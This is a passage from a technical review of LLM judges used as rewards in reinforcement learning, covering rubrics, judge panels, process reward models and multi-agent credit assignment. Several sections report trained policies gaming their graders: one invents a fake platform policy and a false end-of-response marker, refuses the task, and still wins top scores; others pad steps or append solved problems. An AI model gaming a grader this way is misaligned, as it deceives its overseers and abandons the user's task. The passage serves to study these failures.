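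The panel is not clearly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge it was checking. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the errors the panel found in the strong judge's grading may therefore be the panel's own. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how high any judge can score.

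### A rubric that omits what matters

Suppose an explanation of a blood-pressure drug meets every criterion in its rubric but also says, wrongly, that patients can safely stop taking the drug suddenly. If no criterion covers that claim, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly will give the explanation full marks. Because the fault is in the rubric, a stronger judge cannot correct it by following the rubric more closely.

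Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of failure by having the same three frontier models judge answers with and without the rubric. The judges compared answers to the medical prompts from before and after training in the run with the strong judge. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

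| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

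However, the 78.4% comes from a comparison whose instructions favored the untrained model's style. The judges had no rubric and were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate long answers with several errors below short accurate ones. A separate count of factual claims found more incorrect ones after training, but mainly because the trained model made more claims of every kind. Meeting more criteria had almost no relation to the *share* of claims that were wrong. Readers who want thorough answers might rate the trained model higher than these judges did.

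Stronger judging still reduced the damage. Overall quality fell in all four runs, by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one on medical prompts, and by 1.65 and 0.31 on science prompts. A more balanced rubric may also help. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid, quality fell by only 0.24 points. But HealthBench also has different prompts and rubric authors, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of balance. The study didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

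*Rubric Dropout* tests a change that needs fewer resources, which is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. No single criterion then counts toward the reward every time. All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria, or comparisons within the group would be meaningless. On science prompts, dropping half the criteria reduced the late fall in the gold score from about 22 points to 16. On medical prompts, the late score was only one or two points better.

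Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tries dropping similar criteria as a block, which helps further. But neither version can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

### The self-internalization gap

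Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which compares how a policy writes with and without sight of the rubric:

1. Give the policy a prompt together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers when it can see the rubric.
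3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the value in step 2 from the value in step 3, and average over 300 prompts.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria.

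The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judges, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end and so gave no sign that training should stop. The team checked that answers written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout training, because the gap could also close if those answers got worse. They were far better than anything the trained policies wrote without it. On medical prompts, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, and the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without it.

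Stopping at the gap's peak brought only a small practical gain in the medical runs where the team calculated the benefit. It lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while trusting the training judge lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The measure also can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

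### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it reason before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges that write out their reasoning with judges that give only a score. As in the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they treated a stronger model's scores as the truth. This gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

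The agreement column below shows how well each judge matched the gold scores on held-out answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high training scores |
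| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict what would happen in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet policies exploited it badly. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. Longer reasoning improved the policies' results under the gold judge, which were worst when the training judge wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning, better at about 200, and best at about 980.

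When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising gold scores, they found that the model had learned to mislead the gold judge. One prompt asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. The model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused on the grounds that the platform's policy forbade writing essays. It then added a marker that falsely signalled the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented policy banning the user's request. The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. All of the roughly 100 answers the team inspected used this strategy.

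The judge's instructions already told it to give very low marks to answers written to manipulate the score. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, without success. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers developed similar tricks and scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3. Policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the starting model matters too.

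A judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning probably also copied its weaknesses, so the same responses misled both. This would explain why the gold scores kept rising only when the judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for GPT-4.1, which played no part in training the judges.

### When the truth is another model

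Treating a larger model's scores as the truth is reasonable for studying how far a small judge drifts from that model, but it can't establish whether the answers are good. In this experiment, a chart of those gold scores would have shown steady improvement even though the policy was refusing to do its task.

Falling gold scores are more informative than rising ones. *Rubric Dropout* notes that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training score rises. A fall therefore suggests something has gone wrong, unless the gold judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. A rise can mean that the work is better or that both judges have the same weakness. Experiments with a gold judge can therefore miss any exploitation that works on both judges, as can the injected-bias experiments of Wang and colleagues. Tasks that software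 can check avoid this problem, but those are the tasks where developers least need a judge.

### Good overall agreement, poor choices

Developers who compare judges usually report agreement across many prompts, but GRPO training depends on the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the answers to an easy prompt all deserve about 0.9, and those to a hard prompt all deserve about 0.3. If a judge gives every answer to the easy prompt 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.3, its scores will correlate almost perfectly with the correct ones. But the scores can't identify the best answer to either prompt, and every advantage computed from them is zero.

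Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied reference scores. Across all answers, the correlation between the two was 0.47. Among answers to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Landesberg then calculated how much the judge's choices were worth:

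recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

The judge, GPT-5, recovered 21% of the possible improvement and picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. If four answers deserve scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, choosing at random yields 0.74 on average, compared with 0.90 for choosing the best answer.

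Easy test cases can hide the weakness. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between good answers. Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely also raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but it left recovery almost unchanged because it did not reorder the answers.

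On a smaller set of 500 prompts, stronger judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. GPT-5.2 recovered 69% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 48%, and Llama-3.3-70B recovered 19%. All three had a higher correlation overall than within prompts.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% of pairs to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four answers, which also counted the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. It also takes more computation in training, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Liu and colleagues' runs took about six times as long with a judge that compared pairs. Landesberg studied selection from fixed sets of answers, so we don't know how much these ties and misrankings would slow a training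 run.

### When does a panel of judges help?

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better together. Averaging works when judges make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. Suppose each judge's errors have variance E and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k judges then has error variance

E × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with fewer votes. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

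effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

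| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 5 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 (Kohli's panel) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The last row is close to what happens when one model votes repeatedly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models on one benchmark. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

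Kohli's panel got 72.0% of the items right, while independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to get about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% and beat the panel on two other sets of sentence problems and on a benchmark of preferences between answers. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would be almost impossible if the judges' errors were independent. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

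Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 items where a cheaper kind of judge was confidently wrong.

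Panels are still useful despite Kohli's result. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. That gain helps a developer who has no trusted labels and so can't tell which judge is best. Disagreement within a panel can also flag uncertain cases. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, but even on the easiest items the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

In training, averaging across judges mainly removes random errors and leaves the errors they share, which a policy can learn to exploit. A panel should offer some protection against tricks that work on only one member, since a trick must work on five of nine judges to win a majority vote. The amount of protection depends on how often tricks transfer between models, and the invented policies transferred from a small Qwen judge to gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The panel studies all used fixed answers, so they did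 not measure what a policy would find if it trained against the whole panel.

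## What goes wrong when the judge assigns credit or blame?

A single score for a whole answer gives little information about its parts. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, GRPO makes the six sound steps less likely along with the mistake. A solution can also contain a false step and still reach the right answer, and training then reinforces the false step. Over many answers these errors partly cancel, because sound steps appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones. Long tasks provide few scores for this averaging, because an agent that sends hundreds of messages still gets only one score at the end.

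Developers use judges to divide credit among steps or agents. This requires many more verdicts than a single overall score does, and a rule for turning those verdicts into rewards. A policy can exploit that rule even when the verdicts are right.

### Marking the wrong steps

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, keep a rule that checks the final answer and add a judge that lists the faulty steps. The judge is a general-purpose model of 70 or 72 billion parameters with no special training. It reads each solution four times, and software combines the four lists, for example by keeping the steps that appear on at least half of them. Each token then receives

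token reward = 2 × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the token belongs to a wrong step, otherwise 0)

If a solution's answer is right, its tokens score 2 in sound steps and 1 in wrong steps. If the answer is wrong, they score 0 in sound steps and −1 in wrong steps. Any token in a solution with a right answer therefore scores higher than any token in a solution with a wrong answer, however the judge labels the steps.

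Across four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% with this reward and 31.2% with a reward for the final answer alone. The answer-only run is a weak comparison, because the model had scored 31.3% before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 23.7% with this reward and 21.6% with answer-only training.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.9% on mathematics with a penalty of 1 and 23.2% with a penalty of 5. When the penalty was too heavy, Xie and colleagues saw answers grow longer and the average reward per token rise while accuracy fell. The policy was filling its solutions with long, easy steps that were correct, so this could happen even if the judge made no mistakes.

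Xie and colleagues call these credits deterministic because the judge decides whether a step is right instead of estimating the chance of eventual success. The decision can still be wrong, and because the mark is only yes or no, a doubtful step gets the same mark as a plainly false one.

### Adding up the step scores

When a process reward model scores the steps, the usual rule credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later ones:

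credit of step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this rule wrecked training almost at once. Their alternative, PURE, uses the lowest score instead of the total. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. To avoid rewriting the training software, they multiply each score by a weight and then add as before:

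weighted score = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (sum of exp(−rⱼ/T) over all steps j)

Low scores get large weights. As the setting T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step and the total becomes that step's score.

The table shows one answer from the training data, step by step, with T set to 1 and the group baseline left out. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem. The other six are attempts to solve it, and the process reward model gives four of those six negative scores.

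| Step | Content | Score | Credit when summed | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
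| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the scores are summed, the update makes thinking steps much more likely and solving steps less likely, even steps 4 and 6, which scored well. The model learned to think about problems and never solve them. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

PURE lowers the probability of every step in this failed answer, with the largest drop at the first wrong step. The sound reasoning steps are still penalized somewhat, much as they would be with a single final reward. Training stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for a run that used known answers. It needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

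Using the minimum can also reward an answer that attempts nothing, because such an answer contains no wrong step. If the answer in the table had stopped after step 3, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. At training step 270, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This type of process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the process reward model alone.

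They then supplied known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rewarded correct final answers on those. Training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3%. Most of the five-point lead over answer-only training came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the score was 82.5%, compared with 60% for answer-only training. With two other starting models, the leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

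Even with a few known answers, training could still collapse at some settings. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, another model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the answer check still accepted. The model collapsed within five updates, at step 365.

### Exploits in the arithmetic

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to grade each step of a solution with an explanation, then grade the whole solution as right or wrong. They tried four ways of turning this output into a reward. Without extra restrictions, policies exploited all four rewards, in three kinds of ways.

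The simplest reward was the judge's final verdict. The policy learned to follow a failed attempt at the real problem with a different problem that it had solved correctly. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

Another version gave partial credit for sound steps:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged right) + 0.6 × (final verdict, 1 or 0)

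Here the policy padded its solutions. If the final verdict is 0 and the judge faults one step, a 19-step solution earns 0.4 × 18/19, or 0.379, and a 39-step solution earns 0.4 × 38/39, or 0.390. The difference is tiny, but when the rest of the group ties, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage as large as a much bigger difference would. The policy used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

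A third rule, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. It gives each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps, then subtracts the group's average step reward from each step before adding them up. If that average is 0.2, a correct ten-step solution earns 10 × (0.1 − 0.2), or −1.0, while the same solution written as one step earns 1 − 0.2, or +0.8. Policies soon put everything into a single step. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they subtracted an average from each step's reward.

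Rahman and colleagues blocked the appended problems by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that restriction, training on the judge's final verdict alone produced a model that averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. Random rewards produced no gain, so the improvement was not the effect that lets some Qwen models improve with any reward. The result is good evidence for a judge that checks each step before deciding, but the reward did not use the step verdicts separately.

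Another rule cancelled the update on any step whose verdict disagreed with the direction of the overall advantage. Without a penalty for extra steps, policies padded their solutions under this rule too, and the judge marked few steps as wrong in the longer solutions. The rule averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict. Two of those benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so two or three problems could account for the gap.

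A rising step score may partly reflect wording rather than better reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on competition problems with a process reward model as its only reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. They then had another model reword the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training.

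The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, because nearly all of the solutions were still wrong. The problems were also very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it had few chances to earn a reward through correct reasoning. A second process reward model, which takes the lowest step score as the total, failed as expected from the PURE example. The policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, when its entire output was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

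### Naming the agent and the step

In some systems, several language models work as a team. One might plan, another search the web and a third write the report. When the team fails, a judge can read the record and name the model and step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems. A step counts as a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting what follows, would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the answer. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

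People find the task hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

Accuracy has since improved, though unevenly. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of the difficulty came from incomplete records. Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not what it read. On a new set of 220 failures with complete records, a judge that could search the record found the right step 30.3% of the time. Hiding the inputs and the system description reduced this to 17%.

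In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) ask a judge how each decision used the information it received. Their method averages 66.8% for agents and 57.6% for steps across five sets of failures. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Do, Fang and colleagues (2026) read a model's internal activity instead of prompting it for a verdict.

| Study and failures | Right agent | Right step |
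|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, errors planted in a hand-built system | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Do and colleagues, Who&When, hand-built system | | 34.5% |
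| Do and colleagues, Who&When, automatically built systems | | 47.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues gave the judge the correct answer to the task, but Guo and colleagues did not. Do and colleagues tested on half of each set, which left 29 failures from the hand-built system. They also used some labelled failures to choose their settings. Many of the judges were older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, so the strongest current models may do better.

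The judge's high score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary failures. A planted error is usually the only thing wrong with a run, while a natural failure can contain many mistakes that made no difference. When the judge flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the planted set, but only 11.9% of the time on Who&When. For natural failures, a judge of late 2026 finds the right step between a third and a little over half of the time.

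### Why later steps look guilty

Once an agent makes a mistake, the agents after it work from bad information. Do and colleagues describe a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. The team spent the following steps trying to recover and went wrong again. A judge that scores each step separately will tend to blame one of the later steps, because a wrong click looks harmless in the record next to failed searches and error messages. Do and colleagues call this effect *downstream contamination*.

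Their remedy is to give every step a suspicion score, then raise the scores of earlier steps that suspicious later steps drew on. They estimate how much one step drew on another from the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each word affects the processing of later ones.

A judge that knows only where information came from can blame the wrong step. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. Every later step depended on the program's output, but the program was right. Guo and colleagues therefore have the judge decide whether each agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. Adding these judgments to a record of dependencies raised step accuracy by 2.4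 to 3.4 percentage points in all four sets they checked.

### What misplaced blame does to an update

Suppose a failed run has ten messages, one of which contains the error that made it fail. The training software gives −1 to the message the judge names and 0 to the rest, and the judge names the right message half the time.

If the judge's errors are spread evenly over the other nine messages, it blames each of them in 0.5/9, or 5.6%, of such runs. On average, the real mistake receives −0.5 and each sound message receives −0.056. Training moves in the right direction at about half speed, as one would expect with random errors.

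Downstream contamination makes the judge's errors systematic. Suppose ten kinds of mistake each cause ten of 100 failed runs, and in every run an agent later notices a problem and tries again, without success. The judge blames the real mistake in half the runs, spread evenly across the ten kinds, and the retry in the other half. Each kind of mistake is then penalized five times, and retrying is penalized fifty times. The update discourages retrying ten times as strongly as it discourages any one kind of mistake, although the judge was right as often as before.

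Successful runs that include a retry would offset part of this only if training also rewards steps in successful runs. The size of the effect in practice is unknown. The studies in the table measured accuracy on recorded failures and did not train agents on the resulting blame.

### The penalty on repair

Some labelling methods have this problem by design. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) discusses OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error in a chain of reasoning and labels every later step as wrong. This is a fair approximation when one model is solving one problem, because steps that build on a false result are usually worthless.

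This rule works badly for a team. For example, a planner might ask for sales figures from the wrong year, a database agent might fetch them, and an analyst might notice the mismatch and ask for the right year just before time runs out. The rule would give the analyst's message the same label as the planner's mistake. Enough training on such labels would make the analyst less likely to mention a problem it sees.

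Researchers also disagree about whom to blame when an error goes uncorrected. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is to blame, because its error is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The same answer from a judge could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. In training, the choice of definition determines whether the update mainly teaches agents to avoid mistakes or to catch them.

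### Shares for success, preferences for failure

Yang and colleagues propose treating successful and failed runs differently. When the team succeeds, each agent receives its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of how much a member adds to a group. It is the average rise in the score when that agent joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join.

Suppose a planner and a database agent together score 0.8. The team scores 0.4 if a basic stand-in replaces the planner, and 0 if stand-ins replace the database agent or both agents. If the database agent joins first, it adds 0.4 and the planner adds another 0.4. If the planner joins first, it adds nothing and the database agent adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives the database agent 0.6 and the planner 0.2, which add up to the team's 0.8. An agent that only duplicates another's work adds little, and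 one that makes the team worse gets a negative share.

A judge then divides each agent's share among its messages. It labels each message +1, 0 or −1, according to whether the message furthers the agent's overall contribution, and

message reward = agent's share × (1/k + λ × (label − agent's average label))

where k is the number of messages the agent sent and λ sets how much the labels matter. With a share of 0.6, λ = 0.2 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, the rewards are 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. They always add up to 0.6, so a wrong label only moves credit between one agent's own messages. That limits the harm a judge can do at this stage. A useless message can still earn something, however, and training would reinforce it unless the software also subtracted a baseline.

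A failed run scores zero, so there is no credit to divide among its messages. Instead, a judge looks for the first harmful message, and training pairs that message with a better one for the same point in the run. A separate judge checks whether each later message helped get the task back on track, so that attempts at repair can earn credit.

Yang and colleagues suggest using a binary search to find the first harmful message with few checks. The search checks whether the run was still on track at its midpoint, then repeats the check on one half. This finds the first error only if a run that goes off track stays off track. If the team repairs one mistake and later makes a fatal one, the search may return either, depending on where the midpoint falls. The method is therefore least reliable on runs that contain successful repairs.

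Yang and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 to discuss newer work, including SHARP, which applies Shapley credit to teams of agents, but they still leave experiments on their own framework to future work.

### Credit without a judge

Developers can also measure what a step contributed. They return the system to its state just before the step, let the policy finish the task several times, and record the success rate. They do the same from the state just after the step. The step's credit is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

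For example, suppose six of eight continuations succeed from the state before step 4, but only two of eight succeed from the state after it. Step 4 gets 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5. If a correction at step 6 raises the rate from two in eight to five in eight, that step gets +0.375. This method rewards repairs without a special rule, and it doesn't penalize the steps in between for the earlier mistake.

The method's weakness is sampling error. With eight continuations from each state, the standard error of the estimate of −0.5 is about 0.22, so the method can detect a disastrous step but not a slightly harmful one. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations from each state. Even with eight, a ten-step answer needs about 80 extra continuations, whereas CAPO's judge reads each answer four times. A group of eight such answers needs 640 continuations.

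Other methods make different trade-offs:

| Method | How it assigns credit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from intermediate states | Change in success rate across a step | Many extra runs, noisy for small effects |
| Shapley values from re-runs | Change in score when a stand-in replaces an agent | Up to 32 versions of a team of five, 1,024 for a team of ten |
| A value network, as in PPO | Learned prediction of the final reward at each point | The prediction can be wrong, and a policy may exploit its errors |
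| Comparing repeated runs | Statistical link between an agent's actions and failure | An action can accompany failures without causing them |

All four still need a score for the finished work. They avoid the judge if software can check the result. Otherwise, a judge has to score every continuation, and resampling then measures how much each step raises the judge's score. Some tasks also can't be restarted from the middle, because the agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as emailing a customer.

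Re-running can also check a judge's guesses about which step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues had a judge propose a few candidate steps, then restarted the system at each one to see whether a change would have prevented the failure. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% when the judge was given the correct answer to the task, and from 26.1% to 27.6% when it was not. The gain may be small because re-running can eliminate a wrong candidate but can't find a step the judge never proposed.

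## What happens to borderline cases when the judge gives one hard number?

A bare score doesn't include whether the call was close, so the training software can't take that into account. This is true for scores of single steps and of whole answers. A call can be close for two reasons. In an *uncertain* case, the question has an answer but the judge doesn't know it. For example, an explanation of a blood-pressure drug might give a starting dose of 5 milligrams, and the judge may be unsure whether that is correct. In a *contested* case, competent people would disagree even if they knew all the facts. One pharmacist might find the explanation plain enough for a patient, while another might think the word "vasodilation" makes it too technical.

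A judge with more accurate pharmacology can settle the dose but not the argument about plain language, because no further fact about the drug shows which pharmacist is right. At best, it can predict how many pharmacists would approve. A judge can also report high confidence in a contested case, so its confidence is a poor way to find such cases.

### When several ratings are reasonable

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items that have more than one defensible rating. It attributes this to missing context, such as who will read an explanation, and to loosely defined criteria, such as whether the explanation is "plain". People may disagree about such items, but a single rater may also think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable.

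Most rating tasks make raters choose a single rating even when several seem reasonable, which loses information. Suppose ten people rate two answers for toxicity. For answer A, all ten think either rating is reasonable, and each picks one at random. For answer B, five are sure it is toxic and five are sure it isn't. Both answers can end up with five votes each way. If a website removes anything that could reasonably be called toxic, all ten raters' judgments would support removing A, but only five would support removing B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover this difference from the forced votes unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several ratings fit, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

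Making raters pick a single rating affects which judge a developer chooses. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when the measure was agreement with these forced choices. When raters could select every rating they found reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with the human decisions.

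More precise instructions can settle some contested cases. The two pharmacists have less to argue about if the instruction is "No word that a twelve-year-old wouldn't know." But someone has to choose that standard, and using a more capable judge doesn't make the choice more correct.

Guerdan and colleagues studied evaluation and didn't train a policy. In training, a judge that resolves every contested case the same way would presumably have the same effect as a judge with a systematic error. If it always agrees with the stricter pharmacist, the policy will learn to write for the strictest reader.

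### How a one-point gap draws the largest penalty

If the judge gives seven explanations 8 out of 10 and an eighth 7, the mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantage of the 7 is (7 − 7.875) / 0.331, or −2.65. If the eighth explanation had scored 0 instead, the mean would be 7 and the standard deviation would be 2.65, so its advantage would be (0 − 7) / 2.65, which is also −2.65.

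If one of eight outputs scores g points below the other seven, it lies 7g/8 below the mean, and the standard deviation is g√7/8. Dividing its deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives exactly −√7, whatever the value of g. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for pass-or-fail rewards, where a failing output gets about −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) if a share ρ of outputs pass. With seven passes in eight, this is also −√7.

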